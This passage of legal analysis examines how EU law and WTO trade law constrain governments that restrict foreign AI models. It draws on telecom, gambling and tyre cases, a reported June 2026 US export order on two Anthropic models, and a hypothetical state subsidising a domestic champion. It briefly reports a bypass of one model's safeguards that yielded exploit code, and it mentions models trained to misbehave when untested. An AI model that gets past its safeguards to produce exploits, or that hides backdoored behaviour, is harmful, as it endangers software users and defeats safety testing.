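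An open-weight model on a server in Prague is nearly the opposite case. The main remaining danger is that its makers may have trained it to behave badly in situations that tests miss, perhaps by writing insecure code for certain users. That is a reason to test the model and keep it away from sensitive work, but a poor reason to ban it everywhere.

Ćapeta's requirement to examine the actual use therefore matters more for AI than it did for Elisa. A ban on "DeepSeek" that covered the app, the company's online service for developers and a copy running on a university's own servers would treat very different risks as the same. A government could probably defend banning the app and the online service by citing data access, but it would need another argument for banning the university's copy.

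### What carries over from telecoms

Ćapeta bases the core of her reasoning on the Court's general case law rather than telecom law. From that case law she takes both the view that EU law still applies when a state acts for security purposes and the duty to justify a restriction with a specific and reviewable assessment. Biondi asked for much the same in tenders for cars and railway equipment, where the Communications Code does not apply. Ćapeta also accepts that the maker and its home country can be part of the risk. This should apply to AI too, since a government can put pressure on an AI company as easily as on an antenna maker.

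Other parts of the opinion do rest on the Code. Because the Code makes network security an EU obligation, Ćapeta could find that EU and national interests converge, and could let Estonia rely on assessments by EU bodies. No comparable EU assessment is known to have named high-risk AI suppliers. A state that restricted such a supplier would have to do its own assessment or rely on tests by Americans, who have interests of their own.

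The Code also gave Elisa the freedom it relied on in court. A company that wanted to keep using a foreign chatbot would have to rely on the Treaty or the e-Commerce Directive instead, and neither covers a service that comes directly from outside the EU. In both disputes over Huawei equipment, the company that sued was a European operator, not Huawei.

The property argument is weaker for AI. Elisa and TDC NET had paid for equipment with years of use left in it, while someone who loses a chatbot subscription can usually replace it quickly. A software company that had built its whole product around one foreign model would be in a more similar position, although a prudent company might have foreseen the risk by now.

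Ćapeta also stressed how much depends on telecom networks, including free expression and the rest of the economy. A government could make a similar argument about an AI system that helps run a hospital or a power grid, but it would have trouble doing so for a chatbot that people mostly use for homework and planning holidays.

### Security or protectionism?

Governments that favour home suppliers can reasonably argue that a supplier's nationality is itself the risk. A technical test may find no difference between a Swedish base station and a Chinese one, but Beijing can give orders only to the Chinese manufacturer. On this view, a state can consistently trust a European AI company while keeping a Chinese one out of its ministries, because the two companies answer to different governments. The Court also accepted in *Campus Oil* that a security measure may benefit a national company.

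The opposing view is that this makes security a convenient label. The evidence is often secret, judges defer to experts, and a measure that protects the public looks the same as one that protects an industry. Huawei's main European rivals are Sweden's Ericsson and Finland's Nokia, and both countries' governments were among those that submitted observations in *Elisa Eesti*. Estonia has no such company, though Ericsson has a large factory in Tallinn. All three countries have good reason to fear Russian and Chinese cyberattacks, and these facts don't prove a bad motive, but they do show how hard it would be for a judge to find one.

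The first view seems right about services that a foreign state can actually control, and the second about what happens when governments apply the security argument too broadly. A judge can check for this without guessing at motives, by asking whether the limit addresses the stated concern. Concern that a foreign government could read users' prompts supports a limit on services that send prompts abroad, but not a rule against models that can write malicious software.

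The same check applies to which countries a government restricts. The CLOUD Act raises the same fear about American companies, so a government that shuts out only Chinese services needs a further reason. Estonia's criteria supply one, since they include past cyberattacks on member states. Ćapeta distinguishes between manufacturers inside and outside the EU, so her distinction gives a French minister no reason to treat a Spanish chatbot as more dangerous than a French one.

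## What protection has an AI company from outside the EU?

Spanish and Chinese AI companies are both foreign in France, but only the Spanish ones have the freedom to provide services there. Third-country providers, meaning companies established outside the EU, do not. The chatbots that European authorities have restricted so far came from American and Chinese companies, which need another way to invoke the case law on consistency.

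### A Swiss lender with German customers

Fidium Finanz, a Swiss company, lent money commercially, mainly to people in Germany. In 2003 the German financial supervisor, BaFin, prohibited this because the company had no German licence, according to the European Commission's case summary, *Fidium Finanz AG v Bundesanstalt für Finanzdienstleistungsaufsicht* (2006). The company argued that lending is a movement of capital. This argument could help a Swiss company because the free movement of capital is the only Treaty freedom that also covers dealings with non-member countries.

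In *Fidium Finanz* (2006), the European Court of Justice held that a German licensing rule mainly restricted the lender's freedom to provide services, and that its effect on capital was "merely an inevitable consequence". The Court therefore assessed the rule only under that freedom. It held that companies established outside the EU, such as Fidium, cannot rely on the freedom to provide services because it is meant to secure a right for nationals of member states, so Germany did not have to show that its rule was proportionate or consistent.

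An AI company has an even weaker claim to the capital freedom, since a chatbot subscription is payment for a service. Companies in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein have the same freedoms as EU companies under the agreement on the European Economic Area. For companies from elsewhere, the rule reflects an agreement among the member states to open their markets to one another, which Switzerland had not joined.

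### What an Irish subsidiary changes

Under Article 54 TFEU, a company formed under a member state's law and based in the EU has the freedoms of an EU national, whoever owns it. Hungary blocked Xella Magyarország, a Hungarian company, from buying a firm with a gravel quarry. A parent in Bermuda owned Xella through German and Luxembourg companies. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that Xella had freedom of establishment regardless of its owners' origin, and that Hungary's worry about local gravel supplies could not justify the veto.

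An American or Chinese AI company that serves Italy through a subsidiary in Dublin is therefore much better protected than one that serves Italy from abroad:

| Protection | Served by an Irish subsidiary | Served directly from outside the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to provide services | Yes, so Italy must pass the proportionality and consistency tests | No |
| Home-state rule for online services | Yes, so Italy must first ask Ireland to act, unless the matter is urgent | No |
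| GDPR | The Irish authority normally leads | Each national authority can act on its own territory |
| AI Act | Protected against conflicting national rules | Same protection, but the provider of a high-risk system or general-purpose model must normally appoint an EU representative |
| Charter of Fundamental Rights | Yes, where EU law applies | Yes, where EU law applies |
| World trade law | Only through a government | Only through a government |

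OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary between the Italian order of 2023 and the fine of 2024, and the court in Rome annulled the fine for that reason. But a subsidiary protects a foreign company only if it is a real business and supplies the Italian users itself. If the users' contract is with the parent in California, Italy is not restricting an Irish service.

A foreign-owned company can have the right to sue in the EU and still lose. RT France was a French company owned by a Moscow organisation that the Russian state funded. When the EU banned its broadcasts after the invasion of Ukraine, RT France could invoke the Charter before the EU's General Court, but the court upheld the ban in July 2022. Foreign ownership can also be used as a security argument against a company, as it was against Huawei in Estonia. William Fry points out that Ireland is most exposed to the ownership rules in the proposed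 Cloud and AI Development Act through its role as the European home of American providers.

### Routes that need no subsidiary

Goods are the easiest case, because imports that have cleared customs move freely within the EU. If Italy limited a Chinese robot or laptop with a built-in AI model that had entered the EU at Rotterdam, the consistency test would apply in full, as it did to the dolls in *Conegate*. A chatbot that people use over the internet is a service, so this protection does not cover it.

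The AI Act is probably the most useful route for a company with no EU establishment. Its duties apply to providers wherever they are based, and so do the accompanying procedural rights, including a right to be heard and access to a court. A third-country provider can argue before a national judge that a state has added duties that the Act does not permit, without relying on the Treaty freedoms. If the Commission addresses a decision to the company, the company can challenge it before the EU courts under Article 263 TFEU, whatever its nationality.

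The Charter's rights to conduct a business and to an effective remedy do not depend on EU nationality. However, member states must respect the Charter only when implementing EU law. A third-country company can therefore rely on it against a member state only if another EU rule, such as the AI Act or the GDPR, applies to the case.

The company's European customers might sue instead, since the freedom to provide services also protects people who receive them. But in *Scorpio*, the Court held that a German concert organiser could not rely on that freedom if the agency it had hired belonged to a national of a non-member country. A customer has a better argument if it sells its own services in another member state. For example, a Dutch software firm that sells Spanish customers a product built on an American model is exercising its own freedom to provide services, which a Spanish ban on the model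 would restrict.

### Trade law as a second consistency test

Most governments have also accepted a version of the consistency test that applies outside the EU. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) limits how the more than 160 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may restrict one another's services.

The duties to let foreign suppliers into the market without caps or bans, and to treat them no worse than domestic ones, apply only to services that a state has listed in its schedule of commitments. The duty to treat all other members alike applies to nearly every service, listed or not, so a government that limits Chinese chatbots but not similar American ones may have to justify the difference. The EU's schedule covers "computer and related services" with few reservations. That category may well include chatbots, although no panel is known to have decided the point.

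A state that breaks one of these duties can still defend its measure under Article XIV if the measure passes two tests. First, it must fall under a listed aim, such as protecting public order, health or personal data, and must generally be necessary for that aim. The public order ground requires a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society, nearly the same phrase the Court of Justice uses. Second, under the article's opening clause, the state must not apply the measure in a way that causes "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" between countries with like conditions, or use it as a disguised restriction on trade.

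Under the test set out by the WTO's Appellate Body, which reviewed panel rulings, a panel decides whether a measure is necessary by weighing the importance of the interest at stake, how much the measure contributes to it, and how much trade it prevents. The state defending the measure must make a plausible case that it is necessary, but need not examine every conceivable alternative. If the complaining government names a milder measure, the state must show why that measure would cost too much, be impracticable, or fail to give the level of protection the state has chosen. The burden of proof was divided in much the same way in the case over Scotland's minimum alcohol price.

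Only governments can bring WTO complaints, and the Court of Justice does not normally let companies rely on WTO agreements to challenge a law. But the Commission can sue a member state for breaching those agreements. In 2017 Hungary required foreign universities to operate under a treaty between Hungary and their home country and to teach in that country too. Central European University was accredited in the United States but had no campus there. In 2020 the Court of Justice held that Hungary had broken its GATS commitments and had shown no genuine threat to public order. It also held that a state bound by those commitments is implementing EU law, so the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights applied. An AI company from outside the EU could ask the Commission to bring a similar case, but the Commission would be free to refuse.

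### Betting on horses

The case closest to *Gambelli* was a dispute between the United States and Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country with a sizeable online betting industry. Antigua complained that three US federal laws, which prohibited betting by telephone or internet across state or national borders, shut out its bookmakers.

The United States first argued that it had never promised to open its gambling market. Its schedule listed "other recreational services (except sporting)", and it said that gambling counted as sporting. The Appellate Body disagreed in 2005, and held that a complete ban was a limit on the number of suppliers, set at zero. A government can therefore be bound on a service it did not have in mind when it made a commitment, and this could easily happen with AI under commitments from the 1990s.

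The first part of the defence succeeded. The panel had accepted that remote gambling carried particular risks of fraud, money laundering, addiction and use by children, because it is fast, anonymous and solitary and its operators can set up cheaply. It had found no concrete evidence on organised crime. It had rejected the defence because the United States had refused to negotiate with Antigua. The Appellate Body reversed that finding because negotiations have no certain result and so cannot be compared with a ban. Antigua had named no other workable alternative, so the Appellate Body held that the ban was necessary to protect public morals and public order.

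The opening clause caused the trouble. Antigua pointed to several kinds of legal gambling inside the United States:

- Several states allowed video lottery machines, and Nevada allegedly let bookmakers take bets by telephone and internet. The panel rejected both points as a rebuttal of the American defence.
- Four American companies took remote bets, apparently without any conviction, while a court had convicted an Antiguan operator who had modelled his business on one of them. The panel counted this against the United States for three of the companies. The Appellate Body did not, because five cases prove little without figures on how many suppliers there were and why prosecutors had acted or not.
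- The Interstate Horseracing Act appeared to allow bets on horse races by telephone or "other electronic media" between American states where such betting was legal.

On the last point, the United States replied that a civil statute could not repeal criminal ones without saying so, so remote betting on horses was still a crime for everybody. The panel was not persuaded, and the Appellate Body upheld its assessment. The United States lost because it had to prove equal treatment and its own statutes left room for doubt. According to the WTO's published findings, it had not shown that it applied the prohibitions to both foreign and domestic suppliers of remote betting. The Appellate Body expressly did not decide whether the horseracing law exempted American companies.

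In *Gambelli*, Italy's encouragement of betting undermined its stated reason for the restriction. In *US–Gambling*, the WTO Appellate Body did not question that the United States wanted to curb remote gambling, and asked only whether the law applied to everyone who offered it. It also agreed that the panel could leave non-remote gambling out of the comparison, because remote supply had its own risks. The Court of Justice might have counted a state lottery's advertisements against the state, but they would presumably have been irrelevant at the WTO.

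The United States also complained that the panel had imposed a "consistency" test that the agreement did not contain. The Appellate Body replied that the United States had claimed not to discriminate at all, so one apparent exemption for domestic firms was enough to rebut that claim. The United States could have argued that any discrimination was justified, but it did not. A government that exempts its domestic AI company would do better to justify the exemption than to deny it.

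Antigua gained little from winning its gambling case against the United States. According to the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), an arbitrator allowed Antigua to suspend obligations to the United States worth up to $21 million a year. USTR also announced that the United States would withdraw its commitment on gambling. By 2017 Antigua put its accumulated losses at more than $200 million and said the United States had offered about $2 million (Intellectual Property Watch, 2017). USTR's case page, *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, still lists the status as "Pending".

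### Tyres from the neighbours

An exemption can also defeat a restriction when it favours some foreigners over others. Brazil banned imports of retreaded tyres, which are old tyres with a new outer layer. They wear out sooner than new ones, and dumped tyres collect water where mosquitoes that spread dengue and malaria breed. The European Communities challenged the ban, and in *Brazil–Retreaded Tyres* (2007) the Appellate Body accepted that it was necessary to protect health. The case was about goods, but the clause it applied is almost identical to the one in the GATS.

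But Brazil had exempted its partners in the Mercosur trade bloc after losing a case that Uruguay had brought there. The panel had accepted the exemption while the imports were few. The Appellate Body held that the number did not matter, because Brazil's reason for the exemption, compliance with a regional ruling, had nothing to do with mosquitoes and the exemption worked against the ban's purpose. It also criticised, on the same grounds, Brazilian court rulings that let domestic companies import used tyres for retreading.

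This is stricter than EU law on one point. In *Petersen*, the Court of Justice tolerated exemptions for a limited group of dentists because they did too little harm to the aim. Under the reasoning in the tyres case, even a small exemption can fail if its reason is unrelated to the aim. A government that limited foreign chatbots for safety but exempted a domestic one because it created jobs would face this problem. The Appellate Body later softened this approach in a case about the EU's ban on seal products, treating the link between exemption and aim as one of the most important factors, though not the only one. It accepted the ban itself but ruled against the EU, finding that the exception for Inuit hunters had favoured those in Greenland over those in Canada.

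### When the state decides what is necessary

Article XIV bis, the security exception, is more permissive and has no clause against discrimination. A state may take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests if the action concerns nuclear materials or services for supplying armed forces, or is taken in time of war or another "emergency in international relations". The words "it considers" led some governments, including the American one, to argue that no panel could review such a decision.

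A panel rejected that argument in *Russia–Traffic in Transit* (2019). Russia had stopped Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory to reach Kazakhstan and other countries, and relied on the matching exception for goods. The panel held that it could decide whether an emergency existed, and it described an emergency as armed conflict, latent conflict, or a severe crisis between or around states. The state decides what is necessary, but it must name its security interests in good faith, and the measure must be a plausible way to protect them. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine clearly amounted to an emergency and the transit ban was plausibly linked to the conflict.

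A government that barred Russian AI during the war in Ukraine would easily qualify for the security exception. Barring Chinese AI because of general rivalry would be harder to defend, since WTO panels in 2022 rejected the American claim that worldwide overproduction of steel was an emergency in international relations. A government would not normally need the exception to exclude Chinese AI from its defence ministry's contracts, because the main GATS duties do not cover government purchasing.

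The United States appealed the steel rulings, which in practice kept them from becoming binding. The Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States blocked new appointments. A government that loses before a panel can therefore stop the ruling from becoming binding by appealing. The EU, China and several dozen other members have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, but the United States has not joined. China could therefore obtain a final ruling against an EU government that restricted DeepSeek, but neither the EU nor China can obtain one against the United States without its agreement.

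### The American order of June 2026

The strictest limit so far on foreigners' use of an AI model came from the model's home country. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model: Fable 5, with strong safeguards against misuse, for the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners to use in defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then reported a way around Fable's safeguards that made it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one.

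On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. The order covered foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties (News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). He cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

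Anthropic complied but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. Its later tests found that eight other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. The tests also did not settle whether someone could have extended the technique to reach the much greater abilities that Fable shared with Mythos, which may have been what the government feared.

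The European Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier accepted that such models raise serious security concerns but said that measures against them "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Foo and Bayer 2026, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*). A day later, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that Europe was "not a security risk" (Xinhua 2026, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*). Both concluded that Europe needed more technological sovereignty. Regnier's position resembles the GATS duty to treat all members alike, and American cloud companies could quote him against the ownership rules that the Commission had proposed earlier that month.

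Four members of the US Congress also raised the question of consistency in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). On 18 June, they asked Lutnick whether the ability that worried him was unique to Anthropic's models, whether his department had tested all models "against the same standard", and whether anyone had given the company a chance to fix the problem first. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of export controls, later said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

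Access returned in stages:

1. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to a list of trusted entities, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, and their foreign employees could use the model too.
2. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and promised the government more testing before future releases.
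3. On 1 July Fable 5 became available worldwide again.
4. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had gained access to Mythos 5, three months after selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

A European judge applying the necessity test would notice that a better filter had solved the reported problem in eighteen days. The government could answer that it had no such filter on 12 June, when it had to decide. But that justifies a short suspension better than an open-ended licence requirement.

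The order's legal basis was doubtful even under American law. Lutnick issued it as an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a single company that it needs a licence. One of the rules he cited covers military intelligence users in named countries, yet he applied the licence requirement to every foreigner. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls that combination unprecedented.

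It is also unclear whether letting somebody use a model is an export. The department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies distillation as the government's best reply, because a rival can train its own model on another model's answers and so extract some of its ability. The essay finds this argument weak, because American export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the runnable form of a program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

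### Why an export limit is a different problem

When a state limits imports to protect its own people, a judge can ask why the same product is safe when a domestic company sells it. That test does not work for export limits. The United States could sincerely fear Russian military use of Fable 5 and see no danger in an Ohio hospital using it, so allowing Americans to use it does not show that the fear is insincere.

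Two other comparisons are more useful. The first is between groups of foreigners. Fear of Chinese and Russian military intelligence explains a limit on those countries, but hardly one on Canadians and Danes, unless the government thought that adversaries would pose as allies. The second is between models. If a Chinese model could already do what worried the government, keeping Fable from Chinese spies would achieve little.

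An export limit also gives less reason to suspect protectionism, since the home company loses its foreign customers. But it may give home users an advantage. From late June, American infrastructure operators could use Mythos 5 to search their systems for flaws, while ENISA was still waiting for access.

Trade law offers little protection to foreigners who lose access. The GATS duties on market access and equal treatment protect foreign suppliers who want to enter a market, but GATS, unlike the agreement on goods, has no general ban on export limits. A European security firm with American clients might complain that the June exemptions gave a tool to its American rivals and not to it. The United States would then invoke the security exception in Article XIV bis, and if it lost, it could appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot hear cases.

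EU law restricts export limits only between member states. In *Alpine Investments*, the Court treated the Dutch ban on cold-calling as a restriction even though the firms' own state had imposed it. If France ordered Mistral to cut off German users, Mistral could sue, and France would have to justify the order. For exports outside the EU, a 2021 regulation lets a member state require licences on public security grounds for unlisted technology with military uses, as the Netherlands did for some chip-making machines in 2023.

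Nobody in Europe had a comparable claim against the American order. The known lawsuit came from Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, which on 23 June asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. Mayer Brown reports that the company argued, among other things, that the government had exceeded its statutory powers.

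## Does backing a domestic AI company undermine a safety limit on foreign ones?

Funding a domestic AI company does not by itself make a limit on foreign ones unlawful. The government can still restrict foreign models if its own company must obey the same limit and the limit fits the danger the government has named. It will probably lose a legal challenge if it exempts the domestic company and cannot show that the company's model is less dangerous. This argument is by analogy.

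### The example

Ruritania, an imaginary EU member state, has put €1.5 billion into a domestic AI company, its champion. The champion's best model took 8×10²⁵ operations to train. An operation is a single calculation, and the number used in training is a rough guide to what a model can do. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the champion's model took eight times that many. A rival company established in another member state offers Ruritanians a chatbot whose model took 2×10²⁶ operations, two and a half times as many as the champion's.

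Ruritania now limits AI models, and the responsible minister says this is because strong models help people break into computers. In this example, the AI Act does not displace the measure, although in reality it often would. The rival is established in the EU and can invoke the freedom to provide services, so Ruritania's measure has to pass all the tests.

Ruritania could write the limit in five ways:

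| Version | Suitable? | Consistent? | Necessary? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The champion is exempt by name | Hardly, because users can switch to the champion | No | No | Unlawful |
| 2. A neutral limit at 10²⁶ operations spares the champion | Partly, because operations are a rough measure of danger | Depends on why Ruritania chose the number | Doubtful | Open, but leaning unlawful |
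| 3. One strict rule binds everyone and the subsidy continues | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the rule is excessive | Lawful |
| 4. Only a supervised home provider gets a licence | Perhaps | Perhaps | No, if the rival would accept the same supervision | Unlawful |
| 5. The limit covers state use only | Yes | Yes, if offices treat both companies alike | Usually | Lawful |

### Exempting the champion by name

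In the crudest version, Ruritania bans public access to any model trained with more than 5×10²⁵ operations but exempts its national champion. The foreign rival's model is then banned even though the champion's model also exceeds the limit.

This is open discrimination, or very close to it, so Ruritania could probably rely only on the short list of Treaty grounds, which includes public security. The ban would do little for security, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack could ask the champion's chatbot instead of the rival's. Britain lost *Conegate* for much the same reason, after seizing imported dolls of a kind that its own manufacturers were free to make.

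Ruritania might point out that the ban also hurts other Ruritanian developers, because it exempts only one company. That defence failed in *Du Pont de Nemours Italiana* (1990), which concerned an Italian law that made public bodies buy at least 30% of their supplies from firms in the south of the country. The Court held that the law breached the free movement of goods even though it disadvantaged firms in Milan as well as firms in France.

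A better argument is that the champion's model is safer, perhaps because government testers have had full access to it. That argument holds only if the same tests, run on both models, show a real difference. Even if they do, an exemption by name would be hard to defend, because Ruritania could instead exempt every model that passes the tests, including the rival's if it later passes.

### A neutral limit that spares the champion

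Suppose instead that the law names no company and bans public access to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The domestic champion's model is 20% below the limit, and the foreign rival's is twice the limit.

The Court looks at a law's effects as well as its wording, as it did with Hungary's mining fee. An older tax case is an even closer parallel because it also involved a numerical threshold. France charged car owners a yearly tax that rose gradually with the power of the car, and a special tax above a certain rating. The special tax was nearly five times the highest ordinary one and applied only to imported cars, according to an Advocate General's opinion published by the Court of Justice of the European Union (1990). In *Humblot* (1985), the Court held that France could not charge it. Lazăr, in *Historic Tax Case‑Law of the Court of Justice of the European Union*, calls the judgment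 a landmark of European tax law.

Ruritania could reply by citing the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Elisabeth Jacquier, née Casarin v Directeur Général des Impôts* (1995), which accepted that a top tax band may contain only imported cars, as long as the higher rate does not steer buyers towards domestic ones. Taxes have their own Treaty article, but the reasoning carries over well. The law barely helps the champion if Ruritanians who lose the rival's chatbot can choose among six other foreign ones below the limit, but it works like an import barrier if the champion has the only strong model left.

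Ruritania also has to justify setting the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, when the EU's own is ten times lower. A count of operations is convenient because a company knows it before anybody has tested the model, but it measures how much computation went into the model rather than how dangerous the model is. If the champion's engineers learned to get as much from one operation as the rival had got from three, their 8×10²⁵ operations would be equivalent to 2.4×10²⁶ of the rival's, and the permitted model would be the more capable one. Testing what each model can do would be more accurate and probably less restrictive, since a capable model with good safeguards could stay on the market.

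The deciding fact is how Ruritania arrived at 10²⁶. Its defence would be stronger if government scientists had proposed that number before anybody in the ministry knew the champion's figure. The defence would probably fail if the drafts had said 5×10²⁵ until the champion complained. Ruritania's later conduct counts as well, because judges have to consider how a restriction develops over time. With €1.5 billion the champion will presumably train a larger model, and if Ruritania raises the limit in the week that model is ready, the rival will need little other evidence that the limit favours the champion.

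### One strict rule while the subsidy continues

In the third version, nobody may release a model trained with more than 5×10²⁵ operations until an independent laboratory has found that the model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks work. The rule covers both companies' models, and Ruritania keeps funding the champion.

Ruritania should win this case unless the laboratory demands far more than the danger justifies. A customer who leaves the rival gets a model that has passed the same test. A government can pay a company to develop a product and still require the product to be safe, as governments have long done with medicines.

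Ruritania does have to be careful about how it pays. Germany planned to charge both German and foreign drivers for using its main roads, while cutting the tax on vehicles registered in Germany by at least as much. Austria sued, and in 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union found that the charge and the tax cut together discriminated against drivers from other member states, although its Advocate General had advised it to dismiss the case. Germany argued that its residents already paid for the roads through the vehicle tax, but the Court wrote, as quoted by Courthouse News, that Germany "has produced no details of the extent of that contribution".

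The same arithmetic would apply in Ruritania. Suppose the laboratory tests cost each company €20 million a year. If Ruritania raises the champion's grant by €20 million when the rule takes effect, only the rival bears the cost. If it raises the grant by €10 million, the champion still pays half the cost of its tests.

The Court dealt with both situations in a case about levies, *Compagnie commerciale de l'Ouest v Receveur principal des douanes de La Pallice-Port* (1992). A state may charge a levy on domestic and imported products alike and spend the proceeds only on the domestic ones. If that spending fully offsets what domestic producers paid, the levy counts as a customs duty, which EU law prohibits. If it offsets only part, the levy is to that extent a discriminatory tax.

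A safety rule is not a levy, but a judge could apply the same test to the champion's grant, and the deciding question would be whether the grant refunds the champion's cost of complying with the rule. Money that Ruritania had promised earlier for chips and researchers would be much harder to challenge on that ground. The Commission would review that money separately under the state aid rules, and its approval would not affect whether the safety rule is lawful.

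### A licence for one supervised home provider

Ruritania now allows only its domestic champion to offer powerful models to the public, and sends inspectors to the company's offices. The government borrows the argument for gambling monopolies, that a single supervised provider steers customers away from unsafe services.

Even in gambling, the Court sets conditions on how a state chooses an operator. In *Sporting Exchange* (2010), a Dutch case about online betting, it held that a state normally has to award a licence through a transparent procedure. The state may skip the procedure only for a public operator under its direct supervision, or for a private operator whose activities the authorities strictly control. A non-profit lottery foundation might fit that description, but a company with €1.5 billion of public money and instructions to compete worldwide hardly does.

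The necessity test is a bigger obstacle for Ruritania. The rival could offer to accept the same inspections and to let Ruritania suspend its service in an emergency. Ruritania might answer that its inspectors have no authority in the rival's home country. That is a real difficulty, but Ruritania can make access to offices and records a condition of the licence. The outcome therefore depends on whether a foreign applicant that accepts the same supervision can get a licence. If it cannot, Ruritania will probably lose.

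### Limits on state use only

In the final version, Ruritania regulates only its own offices. No model trained with more than 5×10²⁵ operations may handle tax files or police records until it has passed the laboratory's tests. This version is the easiest to defend, because the state is acting mainly as a customer and Ruritanians can still subscribe to the rival's chatbot at home.

Ruritania would undermine its case if it then gave the same offices its national champion's untested model. Procurement law requires it to treat bidders from other member states equally, and under *Du Pont* a quota for favoured domestic suppliers also breaches the Treaty.

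The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would not help Ruritania either. Even its strictest level, which according to Inside Global Tech bars any entity in a third country from controlling how the software develops, guards against control from outside the EU. It gives Ruritania no reason to exclude a company from a neighbouring member state.

The Act also does not specify how much more a state may pay a supplier it considers secure. Eubelius contrasts this with the Industrial Accelerator Act, another Commission proposal, which presumes that a price difference of more than 25% is disproportionate.

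In this version the deciding fact is whether the rival could bid for the same work on the same conditions.

### If the minister gives a different reason

These results all assume that Ruritania wants to reduce a dangerous ability, whoever owns the model. Most of them change with the stated aim.

| Stated aim | Does the €1.5 billion contradict it? | What the limit should depend on | What follows for the rival |
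|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce dangerous capability in anyone's hands | Yes, if the money buys the same capability without the same limits | What a model can do and how well its safeguards work | It must meet the same rule as the champion |
| Protect users' data | No | Where the data goes and who can read it | No reason to exclude it, because the GDPR binds both companies |
| Keep control over supply | No, the money serves this aim | Whether the service would continue in a crisis | Ruritania may keep a home supplier in reserve, but a ban goes too far |
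| Security against a particular foreign state | No | Whether that state can give the provider orders | No reason to exclude it, unless that state controls it |

The subsidy counts against Ruritania only if the limit is meant to prevent cyberattacks. If the aim is to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, paying for a domestic one makes sense. Ministers therefore have an incentive to cite data or sovereignty instead of cyberattacks, and *Petersen* suggests that judges may consider an aim that nobody mentioned when the law was passed.

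But a new aim needs a different limit. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would be unsuitable for protecting data, because the number of operations used to train a model does not determine where the company stores users' conversations, and a small chatbot with careless owners can leak more than a large one. Ruritania also could not argue that data is safer at home than in the rival's country, because Article 1(3) of the GDPR forbids member states to restrict the movement of personal data within the EU for reasons of data protection.

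Control over supply is a better reason, and *Campus Oil* supports it. The Court let Ireland require importers to buy from the national refinery, but only in the amount needed to secure a minimum supply in a crisis and keep the refinery able to produce it. By analogy, Ruritania might require its hospitals to keep a domestically run model ready as a backup. Anthropic's sudden withdrawal of two models in June 2026 would be useful evidence that services do stop. That evidence would not justify barring the rival, because a country with fewer suppliers depends more on those that remain.

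Ruritania could justify a limit on a Chinese or Russian company as protection against a foreign state, but the reasoning in *Elisa Eesti* does little to justify limiting a company from inside the EU. The security argument is therefore strongest against the companies least able to sue under the Treaty.

### Is funding an AI company like promoting a lottery?

In *Gambelli*, Italy urged consumers to bet and collected money when they did. Ruritania is spending public money on engineers and chips, which does not by itself persuade anyone to use a chatbot. Its development grant is therefore much weaker evidence of inconsistency than Italy's promotion of betting. That would change if a minister told television viewers to switch to the domestic company's chatbot, or if Ruritania had spent the €1.5 billion on shares in the company. As a shareholder, it would stand to gain whenever a customer left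 the foreign rival.

Gambling also differs from AI in that it mainly harms the people who gamble, so a state that promotes it adds to the harm. Most people who use a capable AI model harm nobody, and Ruritania is worried about the few who would use it for attacks. Ten million Ruritanians could use the domestic champion's chatbot for homework without undermining the policy, provided the chatbot reliably refuses to help hackers.

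However, building the product matters more with AI than with betting, because once a model with a dangerous ability exists, somebody may steal it, its owner may publish its weights, or its safeguards may fail. If Ruritania claims that models above 10²⁶ operations are too dangerous for anybody to build, and then pays its national champion to build one, it contradicts itself more plainly than Italy did. The closest gambling cases are the German ones, in which the state restricted sports betting while expanding slot machines it considered more addictive.

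Whether Ruritania contradicts itself depends on what it claims. It can say that a model is too dangerous to release without controls and still fund a similar one that stays under control, just as a state can keep a dangerous virus in a secure laboratory and forbid its sale. It can hardly say that nobody should build such models while racing to build the first one. A government in a race is also tempted to cut testing short, so the champion's grant agreement might be useful evidence for a judge. If the agreement sets deadlines for capability but none for safety, the minister's statements about danger will be less convincing.

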